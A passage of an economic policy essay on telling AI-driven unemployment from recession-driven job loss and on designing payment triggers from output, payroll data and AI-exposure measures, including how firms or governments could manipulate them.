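The unemployment rate alone doesn't show whether AI or a recession is putting people out of work. It reached 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of those rises. The cause matters because a recession calls for temporary help, while a lasting fall in the demand for labour may call for permanent help.

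Output can partly distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. In a recession, production and profits usually fall along with employment, whereas Anthropic describes its third level as unprecedented unemployment alongside record output. A government could therefore expand the payment when employment had fallen but output per person had reached a new high. This rule would have given a false alarm after the 2008 financial crisis, because American output passed its earlier peak by 2011 but employment didn't until 2014. It would also miss job losses from so-so automation, which adds little to output.

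No test can reliably show at the start whether AI or a recession is causing job losses, so it would be sensible to begin temporary payments as soon as employment falls sharply, whatever the cause, and decide later whether to make them permanent. If employment was still low several years after output had recovered, a recession would be a much less likely explanation. A mistake would then mean some unnecessary months of support instead of an unnecessary permanent programme.

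Delay is a known problem with rules of this kind. Since 1970, a federal programme called Extended Benefits has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Payroll data could reduce the delay. Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson's team now runs a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations almost in real time.

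A law that used such data as a trigger, however, would have to specify which occupations are exposed to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, compared five measures of this exposure. Some use records of what people do with AI, while others use judgments about what it could do. The measures differ most for the jobs that people often consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A legislature could therefore make a payment start sooner or later by its choice of measure.

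Companies could also influence some triggers. If attributing layoffs to AI raised their taxes, employers would give another reason. If it brought their former staff better benefits, they might cite AI even for layoffs it didn't cause. Anthropic wants AI developers to report how customers use their systems, but a developer that expected to pay for displacement would have a reason to present its products as helping workers rather than replacing them. Firms can also shift profits abroad, which would reduce a payment tied to non-labour income. The national employment rate is harder to manipulate, because no single company can change it much and an independent statistical agency can measure it by asking people whether they have a job.

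Politicians remain the largest risk, since a government short of money can suspend a formula as easily as it can reject one. Confiscating shares people already held in their own names would probably be harder. That is a good reason to combine a small payment with investment accounts, though neither would be enough to live on at first.
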